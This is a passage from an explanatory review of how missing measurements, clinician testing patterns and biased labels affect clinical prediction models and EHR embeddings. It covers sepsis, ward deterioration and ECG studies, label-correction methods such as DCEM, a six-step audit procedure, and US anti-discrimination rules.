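For sepsis, the timing of the prediction also matters. The models in the table used data from the whole stay, including tests ordered after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. When Singh and colleagues predicted sepsis hour by hour, using only data recorded so far, indicators lowered the AUROC from 0.766 to 0.757. They led to earlier detection but also to more false alarms. Most bedside tools also predict from the data recorded so far, so gains measured on complete stays are a poor guide to the value of indicators in those tools.

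The sepsis models were trained at one hospital system and tested at another, and missingness indicators still helped with complete stays. However, Singh and colleagues report that many entries in the competition that supplied these data did much worse at a third hospital system, which no competitor had seen, and that the drop was larger for models with elaborate missingness features than for those with simple indicators or none.

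### Blanks on a general ward

General wards are a harder test of filling in gaps than intensive care because staff measure patients less often there. Sun, Engelhard and colleagues (2024) used 105,198 hospital stays at Duke University Hospital to predict whether a patient on a general ward would die or move to intensive care within 12 hours. Staff ordered five of the 12 laboratory tests regularly, and these were missing about half the time. The other seven depended more on a doctor's concern and were missing about 90% of the time. Among patients who deteriorated, 40% had a lactate test at some point, compared with 14% of the others.

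Chained equations did worst with all three types of model the team tried. This would be expected if doctors order tests when they suspect a problem. The method estimates missing values from the data of tested patients, who are sicker than untested ones in ways that the other columns do not fully capture.

For the two models that considered each 12-hour block separately, carrying the last result forward, and assuming a normal value if there was none, worked best. For a recurrent network, which reads the blocks in order, the two best methods kept "not measured" as a separate state. One sorted each result into low, normal, high or unknown. The other, a *missingness embedding*, turns a measured value x into x × a and a missing value into b, where a and b are short lists of numbers that the network learns for each test. The network can therefore learn what a missing value means, and the representation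 includes the measurement pattern by design.

These methods suit tests that doctors order when they suspect a problem, but they could do harm where patients lack tests for other reasons. The normal range for lactate in the study was 0.5 to 2.2, so the normal-value method fills a blank with the midpoint, 1.35. If an untested patient's true lactate is 5, the model still receives a normal value. A group that doctors test too little would have more such errors. Whether this happened at Duke is unknown, because Sun and colleagues did not report accuracy by patient group.

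Using transfer to intensive care as the outcome also favours methods that treat missing measurements as information. Transfer is partly a doctor's decision, and the worry that prompts a lactate test may also prompt the transfer a few hours later. Some of the advantage of keeping "not measured" as a separate state may therefore come from predicting what doctors will do.

### Completing the problem list

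Gaps are visible in a laboratory table, but not in a problem list, the part of the record where clinicians enter a patient's known conditions. There, a missing diagnosis looks exactly like a disease the patient doesn't have, so models in effect fill every gap with "no". If clinicians diagnose one group less thoroughly, its patients will look healthier than they are.

Teeple, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance*, measured how much this matters for a model patterned on TriageGO, a tool that helps emergency departments decide who needs care first. They used 61,782 visits to Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. After training the model on the lists as they stood when patients arrived, they tested it twice, once with those lists and once with the fuller lists from the end of each visit. These are the results for predicting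 admission to hospital:

| | Black patients, list on arrival | Black patients, fuller list | White patients, list on arrival | White patients, fuller list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.773 | 0.830 | 0.741 | 0.799 |
| False-negative rate | 41.7% | 27.3% | 38.5% | 22.6% |
| False-positive rate | 19.9% | 22.6% | 26.4% | 31.6% |

The fuller lists raised the AUROC by nearly the same amount in both groups and sharply reduced the share of admissions the model missed. The gap in false negatives between the groups widened from 3.1 to 4.7 percentage points, though the change could be due to chance. White patients had a significantly larger rise in false positives. Teeple and colleagues conclude that missing entries in the problem list are unlikely to cause large racial differences in this model's performance.

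That conclusion applies to gaps that staff filled during the visit. About 36% of visits in each group began with an empty list, while 20% of White patients' visits and 24% of Black patients' visits ended with one. Black patients were more likely to leave without seeing a clinician (15.1% versus 12.6%) or to go home from the emergency department (61.9% versus 51.6%), so staff had less opportunity to add to their lists. A condition that nobody diagnosed was missing from the list in both versions of the test.

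The improvement may be overstated, because doctors have more time to enter diagnoses for patients they admit, and admission was the outcome. This is a milder form of the error that Yang and colleagues produced by backdating diagnoses. To check for conditions that arose during the visit, Teeple and colleagues left out updates for sepsis and acute kidney injury, and their results held. But this check doesn't cover old conditions, such as heart disease, that doctors recorded only because the patient was admitted.

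*Mining for Equitable Health* simulated poor access to care by removing entries from records instead of adding them, and accuracy fell more for Black patients. This is compatible with the Baltimore result. Years of missed or scattered care can leave gaps that a single emergency visit does not fill, and the Baltimore experiment could not measure those.

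## What happens when untested patients are counted as healthy?

To train a model, developers need a label for every patient, such as whether the patient had sepsis. Reviewing thousands of charts by hand is too expensive, so they usually derive the labels from test results and count a patient without a result as negative. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, point out that many sepsis models use labels made this way, as do models that predict infections caught in hospital. Developers include untested patients because a model trained only on tested patients may not apply to anyone else. But doctors' testing decisions now affect the labels as well as the inputs, and filling in missing inputs does not correct a wrong label.

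### Two groups with the same disease

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill. Doctors test 80 of the ill patients in group A and 60 in group B, and the test is always right. The model is calibrated to the labels in each group. It flags three-quarters of the patients labelled ill and none of the untested ill patients.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 100 |
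| Patients labelled ill | 80 | 60 |
| Average predicted risk | 8% | 6% |
| True risk | 10% | 10% |
| Ill patients flagged | 60 | 45 |
| False-negative rate according to the labels | 25% | 25% |
| True false-negative rate | 40% | 55% |

The model understates the risk by 20% in group A and 40% in group B. An audit that uses the same labels would find nothing wrong, because the predictions match the labels and the false-negative rates are equal.

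An audit can also lead developers to make the wrong correction. A model that cannot tell the groups apart would predict a risk of 7% for both, which understates the true risk by the same amount in each group. Judged by the labels, this model seems to underestimate risk in group A (7% against 8%) and overestimate it in group B (7% against 6%). A developer who responded by adding group membership as an input would make the model understate the true risk more in group B than in group A.

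### When does unequal testing widen the gap?

Chang and colleagues use the term *disparate censorship* for unequal testing rates between groups when untested patients count as negative. *Undertesting* is a difference in testing between patients with the same risk. If r is a patient's risk given the recorded features, doctors undertest group B relative to group A when

∫ max(0, P(tested | r, A) − P(tested | r, B)) dr > 0.

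Either can occur without the other. For example, a sicker group with the same overall testing rate may still get too few tests.

The paper examines when wrong labels cause gaps in how well a model ranks patients. It compares the AUROC within each group and a cross-group AUROC, which is the chance that the model ranks an ill patient from one group above a healthy patient from the other.

| How the groups differ | When theory predicts no gap |
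|---|---|
| Not at all, either in their features or in what the features say about illness | Always, even with undertesting |
| One group's features put it at higher risk | If doctors undertest only the lower-risk group, or miss no ill patients |
| The same features indicate different risks | If doctors' testing rule in each group weighs symptoms as the disease does, and differs only in strictness |

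In the first case, the model treats both groups alike because nothing in the record reveals the patient's group. The probes for race and sex showed that such records are unrealistic in hospitals. The other two results assume unlimited data and features that completely determine illness.

In simulations, Chang and colleagues trained models on 2,000 patients at a time and compared the models' predictions with whether patients were truly ill. They made the criteria for testing stricter in one group, so doctors missed more of that group's milder cases.

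| Undertested group | Wrong labels in that group | AUROC, low-risk group | AUROC, high-risk group | Difference between cross-group AUROCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0.983 | 0.990 | 0.039 |
| High-risk, strictest rule | 68% | 0.850 | 0.900 | 0.166 |
| Low-risk, strictest rule | 26% | 0.974 | 0.984 | 0.057 |

Undertesting the high-risk group did far more harm than undertesting the low-risk group, mainly because the high-risk group has more ill patients to miss. Under a milder rule that made about 15% of the labels wrong in whichever group was undertested, the cross-group difference was almost the same (0.045 when the high-risk group was undertested and 0.044 when the low-risk group was). When doctors undertested the high-risk group, AUROC fell most in the low-risk group, even though that group had no wrong labels. Ill patients in the low-risk group were mostly mild cases, and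 the model had learned from the high-risk group that mild cases were healthy.

Gaps also grew when, in one group, the symptoms that prompted a test differed from those that signalled illness. This might happen if doctors looked for men's heart attack symptoms in women. Under one fairly strict testing rule, the gap in AUROC rose from 0.024 when the two sets of symptoms matched to 0.113 when they differed considerably. Even when they matched, the strictest rule produced a gap of 0.143. The theory predicts no gap in that case, but it assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't rule out gaps in a model trained on a few thousand patients.

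The paper's evidence from real patients is more limited. In 417,923 admissions in MIMIC-IV, White patients were tested at significantly higher rates than Black patients for seven of nine common tests. For example, blood cultures, which many definitions of sepsis require, were taken in 15.2% of White patients' admissions and 13.0% of Black patients'. These rates show disparate censorship, but they do not show that Black patients were undertested, because they are not adjusted for age or illness, unlike the later comparison of matched emergency visits. Chang and colleagues did not train a model on the real records, so their only evidence about model errors comes from simulations.

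### When the embedding shows who gets tested

An embedding can make the problem worse, because it may encode how often staff test a patient. If z is the embedding and the test is always right, a patient has a positive label only if the patient is both ill and tested, so

P(positive label | z) = P(tested | z) × P(ill | tested, z).

A prediction layer trained on these labels learns the probability that a patient is both ill and tested. If testing is easier to predict from the embedding than illness is, the layer can match the labels fairly well by learning who gets tested.

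Suppose 2,000 patients all have a 10% risk of illness. Doctors test 90% of the first half and 30% of the second, regardless of who is ill, and the embedding encodes only which half a patient belongs to. The labels will include 90 cases in the first half and 30 in the second, so a model trained on these labels will predict risks of 9% and 3%. Its AUROC is 0.63 against the labels but 0.5 against true illness. Test orders predicted sepsis in MIMIC-IV, and some of their accuracy may have arisen in this way.

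Chang and colleagues warn that the error can also reinforce itself. If a hospital uses the model to decide whom to test, patients whom doctors already test often will get even more tests, and the next model will learn from labels that are more skewed.

Experiments on medical images suggest that the harm depends on how easily a model can infer which group a patient belongs to. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports experiments that relabelled a random 25% of one group's positive cases as negative. Accuracy did not fall significantly in datasets where a classifier separated the groups with an AUROC below 0.9. In those datasets, the model could learn the correct relation between image and disease from the other group and apply it to both. The mislabelled group's accuracy fell more where the groups were easier to separate.

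The safer range found in the image experiment may not apply to hospital records, because the experiment removed labels at random within a group, whereas missing labels in a hospital follow the pattern of testing. Probes recovered race from intensive care embeddings with AUROCs of about 0.8, which appears to put them in that range. But an embedding that encodes the testing pattern could reproduce the bias in the labels even if no probe could recover the patient's race. The size of this effect in embeddings of structured records is unknown.

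### Can the data show that a label is biased?

*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) uses causal diagrams to work out when such a bias can be detected. In the diagrams where the illness causes the label, the label is biased if it depends on the patient's group among people with the same true condition. In the example of groups A and B, 80% of ill patients in one group and 60% in the other have a positive label, so the label is biased. The patient's group affects the label through testing, on a path that bypasses the illness.

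The paper's main fairness criterion is *sufficiency*, which requires that patients with the same score have the same rate of the outcome across groups. Under some further assumptions, a model that satisfies sufficiency for a biased label violates it for the true condition. Detecting this violation requires a second measure of the condition whose errors do not depend on group. If patients with the same score differ between groups on this measure, they must also differ in the true condition. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because noise in the measure can obscure a real difference. In the paper's simulation, the violation appeared smaller on the noisier of two unbiased measures.

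Mhasawade and colleagues illustrate this with synthetic data based on a well-known algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical spending. Spending is a biased measure of health because Black patients in the US have less access to care, so they may spend less when equally ill. The team used the number of chronic conditions as the unbiased measure. When the model did not receive race, White patients spent more than Black patients with the same score, but Black patients had more chronic conditions. Adding race made spending equal at the score where patients became eligible for consideration, but widened the gap in chronic conditions. This is the same wrong correction as replacing 7% with 8% and 6% in the example.

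The count of chronic conditions may itself be biased, since a condition presumably enters the data only after a clinician diagnoses it. If Black patients have more undiagnosed disease, the true gap is larger than the gap in the counts. In a hospital, a test that everyone receives would be a better second measure. Death is another possible measure for severe diseases, but it also depends on treatment, which may differ between groups. Mhasawade and colleagues leave open whether a biased label can be identified without an unbiased measure.

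### Provisional labels for untested patients

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, propose a way to train on untested patients without assuming they are healthy. Their method, DCEM, is a form of expectation-maximisation, a procedure that alternates between guessing hidden values and refitting a model to the guesses:

1. Train a model of illness on tested patients only.
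2. Train a second model to estimate each patient's chance of being tested, using the patient's features and group.
3. Keep the test result as the label for each tested patient. Give each untested patient a provisional label, which is the risk predicted by the current illness model.
4. Retrain the illness model on everyone, with a correction for the chance of testing.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the predictions settle.

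The method assumes that test results are correct and that, among patients with the same recorded features, tested and untested patients are equally likely to be ill. It also assumes that a patient's group affects testing but has no effect on illness once those features are accounted for.

In step 4, let p be the model's predicted risk, Q the label from step 3, and t the estimated chance of testing. The model minimises

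L(Q, p) + Q × L(recorded label, p × t),

where L is the usual penalty for a wrong probability. The first term keeps the prediction close to the label from step 3. In the second, p × t is the predicted chance of a *recorded* positive. For an untested patient the recorded label is negative, so this term lowers p, and lowers it more when a test was likely. If Q is 50%, the best p is 35% when the chance of testing was 90%, but 49% when it was 10%. Untested patients from a group that doctors seldom test therefore move up the ranking relative to untested patients from a group that doctors test often.

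The correction means p can't be read as a literal probability, and Chang and Wiens evaluate how well the method ranks patients, not its calibration. They acknowledge that, under their assumptions, a model trained only on tested patients would be right with enough data. The correction is meant for real datasets, in which some kinds of patients are rarely tested.

In one simulation, doctors tested a quarter of the patients, and the group with half as much illness was twice as likely to be tested. Counting untested patients as healthy gave a median AUROC of 0.657. The table compares DCEM with two simpler remedies across different relationships between features and illness. The ROC gap is the area between the two groups' curves of true positives against false positives, and zero means the curves are identical.

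| Method | Median AUROC | Range of AUROC | Median ROC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on tested patients only | 0.808 | 0.623–0.876 | 0.052 |
| The same, giving more weight to patients unlikely to be tested | 0.829 | 0.598–0.874 | 0.048 |
| DCEM | 0.791 | 0.763–0.820 | 0.031 |

DCEM had a slightly lower median AUROC than the simpler remedies, but a smaller gap between groups and a much better worst case. The worst case matters because a hospital does not know in advance how features relate to illness in its patients.

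The second experiment used 5,301 Black and White patients from MIMIC-III. The models received 13 features from the first three hours and predicted sepsis within the next eight. About 90% of these patients had a blood culture, so Chang and Wiens treated the recorded diagnoses as the truth. They then hid some of the diagnoses according to simulated testing rules based on breathing rate and blood pressure. In the main comparison, one racial group was 1.5 times as likely to be tested as the other.

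DCEM had a median AUROC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on the full labels. DragonNet, which estimates the effect of race on testing and subtracts it from the prediction, came next at 0.593 but had a smaller ROC gap than DCEM (0.088 against 0.105). The experiment is a weak test of fairness, because even the model trained on the full labels predicted poorly and the test set had only about 1,060 patients. The simulated rules also did not depend on which laboratory tests the patients really had, so the experiment could not show what happens when the measurement pattern in the inputs predicts which labels are missing.

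Chang and Wiens report several conditions under which DCEM has no advantage:

- **Very little testing:** it did worse than other methods on both measures when the number of tests was less than a third of the number of ill patients.
- **Little testing, but more of it in the sicker group:** other methods left smaller gaps between groups. The biased labels then put patients in roughly the right order anyway.
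- **Plentiful testing:** training on tested patients alone was enough.

DCEM also cannot learn about a kind of patient whom doctors never test.

### When doctors know more than the model

In real hospitals, the most doubtful assumption is that tested and untested patients with the same recorded features are equally ill. Doctors also decide whom to test partly from what they see and hear at the bedside. An invented example with electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, shows how this can reverse a model's predictions. In this example, some heart disease is visible on the ECG, and some is not but often causes symptoms that lead doctors to order a test.

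| ECG | Tested | Of these, ill | Untested | Of these, ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 180 | 90 (50%) | 820 | 10 (1.2%) |
| Abnormal | 720 | 160 (22%) | 280 | 40 (14%) |

Doctors test patients with a normal ECG mainly when something else is alarming, so half of those they test are ill. A model trained on tested patients and given only the ECG therefore predicts a higher risk of illness for a normal ECG than for an abnormal one. Among untested patients, those with an abnormal ECG are more likely to be ill.

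*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) reports such a reversal in three ECG foundation models. The researchers fine-tuned the models on emergency patients who had cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test for blocked arteries, to predict which of them would have an artery reopened or bypassed. Among catheterised patients, the AUROCs were 0.740 to 0.770. They then ranked 65,854 emergency visits with the models, all by patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test. For major cardiac events within 30 days of these visits, the AUROCs were 0.381 to 0.478, worse than guessing.

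The choice of label made a large difference. In a second experiment, the team trained models on Chinese patients who had all undergone an invasive test and applied them to the same untested visits. A model trained to detect heart attacks caused by a fully blocked artery, which often show on an ECG, predicted later cardiac events with an AUROC of 0.709. A model trained to detect unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.310. A model trained on a label that combined several kinds of disease scored 0.517.

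This pattern fits the idea that doctors' additional knowledge caused the reversal, but it does not rule out other explanations. Doctors may avoid catheterising very frail patients, who may have abnormal ECGs and die soon. The outcomes also differed, since the fine-tuned models predicted a procedure and the team tested them on later cardiac events.

In simulations where the cause was known, Schubert and colleagues tried to prevent the reversal by reweighting the tested patients. This worked only when the weights included information that the doctors had and the model did not. DCEM could have the same weakness, because it estimates the chance of testing from recorded features and takes its first provisional labels from a model trained on tested patients. If that model ranks untested patients in the wrong order, those labels will contain the same error, and retraining may not remove it.

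## How can an embedding be audited for these effects?

An audit must test whether the embedding contains the measurement pattern, whether predictions depend on it, and whether this leads to more errors in some patient groups. The usual fairness audit does not address the first two questions. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in health AI. Researchers grouped patients by demographic traits such as sex or race in 90% of the studies, and by features of the institution, such as the type of scanner, in 5%. None of the groupings listed in the review is based on how often staff measured a patient. The search required the phrase "bias mitigation", so it may have missed relevant studies.

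The six steps below combine published tests with extensions that follow from them. An auditor should choose the groups and thresholds before seeing any results, as in the pre-registered sepsis study.

| Step | What it can show | What it cannot show | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Probe the embedding for measurement counts, hospital and patient group | Whether the information is there | Whether predictions use it | Published for group and hospital, inferred for counts |
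| 2. Compare models given only ordering, only values, and both | How much accuracy ordering could supply | Whether the embedding relies on it | Published |
| 3. Thin the records of heavily measured patients | Whether predictions depend on the number of measurements | Whether that dependence is unfair | Inferred |
| 4. Report errors and calibration by group within bands of measurement frequency | Where the errors are | What causes them | Published for groups and bands separately, inferred for the combination |
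| 5. Repeat at another hospital | Whether the findings hold under another workflow | Whether patients or care explain a difference | Published |
| 6. Check a sample against outcomes that do not depend on testing | Whether the labels hide errors | Small gaps between groups | Inferred from work on biased labels |

### Is the pattern in the embedding?

Probes for race, sex and hospital follow the method described earlier. For measurement counts, the auditor would train a small model to predict from the frozen embedding how many laboratory tests the patient had in the past day. Accurate predictions could reflect illness alone, because sicker patients have more tests, so the auditor should repeat the probe among patients with similar test results and severity. If the probe can still predict the count, the embedding probably contains information about workflow as well as illness.

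An auditor can also check which patients lie close together in the embedding. In *A Correspondence Score for Validating Learned Patient Representations in Clinical Tabular Data*, Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut (2026) developed a score that measures whether patients with similar blood counts remain neighbours in an embedding. It needs no outcome labels. They tested it on four blood-count datasets, the largest of which had no missing values, so their results do not cover measurement patterns. But an auditor could calculate such a score twice, comparing patients first by their results and then by which tests they had and when. If neighbours resemble each other more in their testing than in their results, a search for similar patients will partly return patients with similar workflows.

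Step 2 repeats the comparison from the MIMIC-IV preprint, where ordering alone predicted death nearly as well as values did, and adds the embedding to it. If the ordering model is nearly as accurate as the embedding, the embedding's accuracy is weak evidence that it captures physiology.

The auditor can also compare periods with different staffing. In the preprint, the ordering model's AUROC for predicting death was 0.910 for weekday admissions and 0.892 for weekend admissions, while the values model's hardly changed (0.933 and 0.930). This would be expected if orders mean something slightly different at weekends, but the margins of error overlap.

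### Do predictions depend on it?

In step 3, the auditor changes the record but not the model. For the hypothetical patient whose potassium was 5.0 in all six of the day's tests, deleting five of them removes little medical information. If the deletion lowers the predicted risk of death from 12% to 8%, the prediction depends on the number of tests.

Real results vary, so deleting repeat measurements also removes information about the patient's course. To separate this loss from the effect of measurement frequency, the auditor can make two copies of each record. One keeps only the first potassium result. The other keeps all six entries but replaces every value with the first. Both copies contain the same single value, so a difference between their predictions comes from the number and timing of entries. The control is imperfect, because six identical results suggest that the patient is stable.

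The altered records should also look realistic. Laboratories usually measure potassium and sodium together, so a record with one potassium result and six sodium results would be odd, and the model might react to that mismatch. The auditor can avoid this by deleting whole blood draws rather than individual results. The auditor cannot do the reverse and add tests for patients who had few, because nobody knows what the results would have been.

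The closest published experiment uses synthetic patients. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, replaced the columns that stood in for social disadvantage with values typical of another group. They then measured the average change in the prediction:

Δ = average of |f(altered record) − f(original record)|,

where f is the model. Thinning applies the same idea to the measurement pattern. A large change is not necessarily unfair, so the auditor also has to compare errors between groups.

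### Accuracy by how much care patients use

The FoMoH benchmark groups patients by their use of care as well as by sex and race. Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025) presented it in *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, where they compared six EHR foundation models on MIMIC-IV and the records of about 6.7 million patients at Columbia University's medical center in New York. They trained each model from scratch on each dataset, froze it, and used logistic regression on its 768-dimensional embeddings to predict up to 14 outcomes, including death in hospital, readmission, heart attack and type 2 diabetes.

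At Columbia, the team split patients into thirds by the number of days a year with any entry in the record. The gap for each outcome is

gap = the largest value of |AUROC in one group − AUROC in everyone else|.

The table gives averages over the 14 Columbia outcomes, with the gaps calculated from the published results for each outcome. The baseline is the best of four conventional models for each outcome.

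| Model | AUROC | Gap by use of care | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTOR | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| CEHR-GPT | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| MAMBA | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| LLAMA | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| CEHR-BERT | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| CORE-BEHRT | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Best baseline | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

For every model except CEHR-GPT, the gap by use of care was larger than the gaps by race and sex. An audit that covered only demographic groups would have missed the biggest differences. Models with similar overall accuracy could also have very different gaps by use of care. For heart attacks, the AUROC was 0.828 for the baseline and 0.845 for MOTOR, but the gap was 0.261 for the baseline and 0.081 for MOTOR.

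Jeanselme and colleagues attribute the foundation models' smaller gaps to training on a large and diverse population. Another possible reason, which the benchmark does not test, is that the four conventional models take counts of past events as direct inputs. Those counts may tie the models' predictions more closely to how much care a patient uses.

The gaps also don't show that measurement frequency causes the errors. People who use more care also have more and different illnesses, which may make them harder to rank. Some gaps are noisy, particularly for rare diseases, and race was missing for 62% of Columbia patients. The team estimated uncertainty by resampling individual predictions. One patient can contribute several predictions, and the team acknowledges that this method may understate the uncertainty. Askari and Golnari resampled whole patients in their X-ray study. They also set the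 threshold for each diagnosis using one set of patients and measured missed disease in another, which is a good example to follow for this step.

The benchmark's published gaps concern ranking and are not broken down by use of care and race together. Step 4 would add false-negative rates and calibration for each racial group within each third. Suppose staff repeat tests on White patients at the first sign of trouble, but on Black patients only once they are clearly getting worse. Among patients with few tests, Black patients will be sicker. A model that treats few tests as a sign of health will underestimate their risk, and checking calibration among patients with few tests can reveal this. But a higher death rate among Black patients with few tests would not show that Black patients are sicker overall, because the difference in testing affects which patients are in this group.

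### Prediction sets for heavily tested patients

The MIMIC-IV preprint compared its model's reliability across patients for whom doctors ordered different numbers of tests. The model produced prediction sets, which list the outcomes it does not rule out. The researchers chose one threshold so that the sets would contain the true outcome for 90% of all patients. They then checked how often the sets contained the true outcome in each quarter of patients, ranked from fewest orders to most.

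| Orders | Death | Sepsis | Kidney injury | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest | 99.2% | 99.1% | 96.8% | 92.7% |
| Second quarter | 96.8% | 95.0% | 89.2% | 91.5% |
| Third quarter | 89.1% | 91.0% | 86.1% | 87.6% |
| Most | 74.1% | 75.0% | 86.2% | 89.0% |

For death, the sets contained the true outcome for only 74.1% of the most heavily tested patients. When the researchers set a separate threshold for each quarter of patients, coverage was between 89.2% and 90.9% for every quarter and outcome.

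A difference in death rates could produce this pattern even if workflow had no effect on the model. Suppose a model predicts every patient's risk exactly, and a set includes an outcome only if its probability is at least 90%.

| | Patients | Risk of death | Prediction set | Sets containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few tests | 1,000 | 1% | Survives | 990 |
| Many tests, lower risk | 900 | 10% | Survives | 810 |
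| Many tests, higher risk | 100 | 40% | Empty | 0 |

Coverage is 90% overall, but it is 99% for patients with few tests and 81% for those with many. This gap arises even though the model estimates every patient's risk correctly, because outcomes are less certain among patients who are more likely to die. To reach 90% in the heavily tested half, the threshold would have to drop until the prediction sets for the 100 high-risk patients listed both death and survival, which would make them always correct but useless.

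Other results in the preprint fit this explanation. Coverage for death was 97.2% in the youngest quarter of patients and 81.3% in the oldest. Across racial groups, coverage was mostly lower where the death rate was higher: 94.2% for Hispanic patients (1.2% died), 89.3% for White patients (2.3%) and 81.5% for patients of unknown race (9.4%). The low coverage in heavily tested patients is therefore a good reason to distrust a single threshold, but weak evidence of a workflow effect. A better test would compare patients with the same predicted risk but different amounts of testing.

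### A second hospital and a second outcome

Repeating the audit at another hospital shows whether its findings depend on one hospital's routines. Jeanselme and colleagues used embeddings from a MAMBA model trained at Stanford to make predictions at Columbia, where they trained only the final prediction layer. The transferred model consistently did worse than both a MAMBA model trained at Columbia and the conventional baseline.

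An auditor should compare several measures of frequency, because no single measure captures how the two hospitals' records differ. Columbia patients had entries on an average of 118 days a year, compared with 29 in a public sample of Stanford patients, but the Stanford patients had about twice as many laboratory tests a year (1,718 against 817). Differences in coding and in the patients themselves may also explain the poor transfer.

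Workflow can also change within one hospital. Mahamadou and colleagues describe a tool considered for use at Stanford that alerts doctors when a patient's next laboratory result will probably be stable. If doctors then order fewer tests, the hospital's other models will receive data with a different measurement pattern, and the audit will need repeating.

Automatic monitoring can help, but its alarm must be adjusted locally. Roy and colleagues simulated a monitor that tracked a fairness gap across overlapping windows of 1,200 patients. At a middle setting, it detected 40 of the 48 shifts they had introduced. All 27 false alarms came from one of the three sets of simulated populations, and 7 of the 8 missed shifts came from another.

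The last step checks whether counting untested patients as healthy has hidden unequal error rates in step 4. The auditor compares the predictions with a second measure of disease, preferably a test that every patient receives. Asking doctors to review a random sample of charts is easier, but a disease that nobody looked for may be missing from the chart too.

A sample large enough to compare groups can be expensive. Roy and colleagues use a standard approximation for the smallest gap that a study has an 80% chance of detecting:

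smallest detectable gap ≈ 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n).

Here n is the number of ill patients in the smallest group and p is the expected error rate. If a model misses about 30% of cases, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 330 ill patients per group. If one patient in ten is ill, the hospital has to test about 3,300 people in each group. Detecting a 20-point gap would require testing about 820 people in each group.

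### How an audit can wrongly find nothing

Roy and colleagues built synthetic data to learn when audits fail. They simulated 16 diseases with 12,000 patients each, and 15 social attributes such as race, insurance and income. The models did not receive these attributes. In some datasets, they inflated columns associated with disadvantage so that the model relied on a misleading proxy. In others, they reversed about 40% of uninsured patients' labels to imitate poor documentation.

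With the right proxy columns and only one kind of bias present, the audit identified the situation correctly in all 144 cases. When the researchers gave it unrelated columns, it missed the biased model in all 48 runs, reporting no material disparity in 36 and attributing the disparity to the labels in 12. Nothing in the output indicated that it had examined the wrong columns. The audit could report only one cause, so when both kinds of bias were present, it attributed the disparity to the model in 21 runs and to the labels in 27.

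The same thing could happen in a hospital if an auditor checked diagnoses and postcodes as possible proxies for race but left out test counts. Auditors should therefore list the columns they examined and explain why they chose them. Roy and colleagues' experiment shows that this failure is possible but does not show how often it happens, because all the patients were synthetic. The experiment also relied on comparison with a matched dataset without bias, which no hospital has.

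Small groups can produce the same false reassurance. In the synthetic data, the largest gap in error rates between age groups averaged 11 percentage points, and it was not statistically significant for any disease. But the smallest age group had only about 30 ill patients, so the test could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more. An audit should report every result with the smallest gap the test could reliably detect.

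*Same Model, Different People* (2026) warns that an audit's verdict may also depend on the numerical settings under which the model runs, so a developer could choose settings that pass. The paper recommends recording these settings with the model. It also notes that common pass marks, such as a maximum gap of 0.05, are rules set by the auditor, not clinical standards.

### When race enters the record late

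An auditor needs to know patients' race to compare racial groups, but race is often recorded late. In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025) studied 5.3 million adults in US primary care whose race eventually appeared in a national registry that time-stamps every update. For about 74% of patients, race was recorded after the first opportunity to report it, and for more than half it took at least 60 days.

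The researchers reconstructed what an audit of the first quarter of 2018 would have found if someone had run it as soon as the quarter ended. Race was available for only 59% of the 1.8 million patients. They compared these results with those based on complete data, using the same health outcomes in both.

The early audit would have underestimated the share of patients who had a blood test for long-term glucose control by 5.6 percentage points for Hispanic patients and 5.3 for White patients. Most errors went in the same direction, so they partly cancelled out when groups were compared. For this test, the average error in the gap between two groups was 1.3 points. Errors were less predictable locally. In Arkansas, the early data showed almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but fuller data showed a gap of more than 5 points.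 Across individual practices, 13% of the estimated rates were wrong by more than 10 points.

Patients whose race was recorded late were older and less healthy, and had more visits. An early audit would therefore leave out many of the patients with the most data, which is a serious problem when the audit is about measurement frequency. Part of this pattern may come from the study's design, which excluded people whose race was never recorded. Someone with one visit and no recorded race would be left out, while patients who kept returning had more chances to be counted as late.

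Estimating race from names and addresses reduced the errors in each group's rates, but it significantly reduced the errors in the gaps between groups for only three of six health outcomes. Some of the delay in obtaining race data arose between the practice and the registry, so a hospital using its own records might have them sooner. Gosciak and colleagues studied rates of disease and testing, not the errors of prediction models, so the effect on a model audit is unknown. The practical remedy is to repeat the audit for the same patients once their records are more complete, and to report patients of unknown race as a separate group. In the MIMIC-IV preprint, that group had by far the highest death rate.

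### What the law requires

Some US rules cover the reporting of care by race, but complying with them does not audit a model. Gosciak and colleagues describe these rules as they stood in mid-2025. Federal rules were due to require states to report core Medicaid quality measures by race from 2027. California required hospitals to submit annual equity reports, and Michigan tied some Medicaid payments to reductions in racial disparities.

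A 2024 federal rule addresses discrimination through clinical decision tools. It was issued under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the main US law against discrimination in health care. As adopted, the rule requires hospitals that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or certain other traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. This duty took effect in May 2025. The rule does not prescribe a statistical test, and the duty to identify tools by their inputs fits embeddings poorly, because an embedding can encode race without having race as an input. However, the rule separately prohibits discrimination through such tools.

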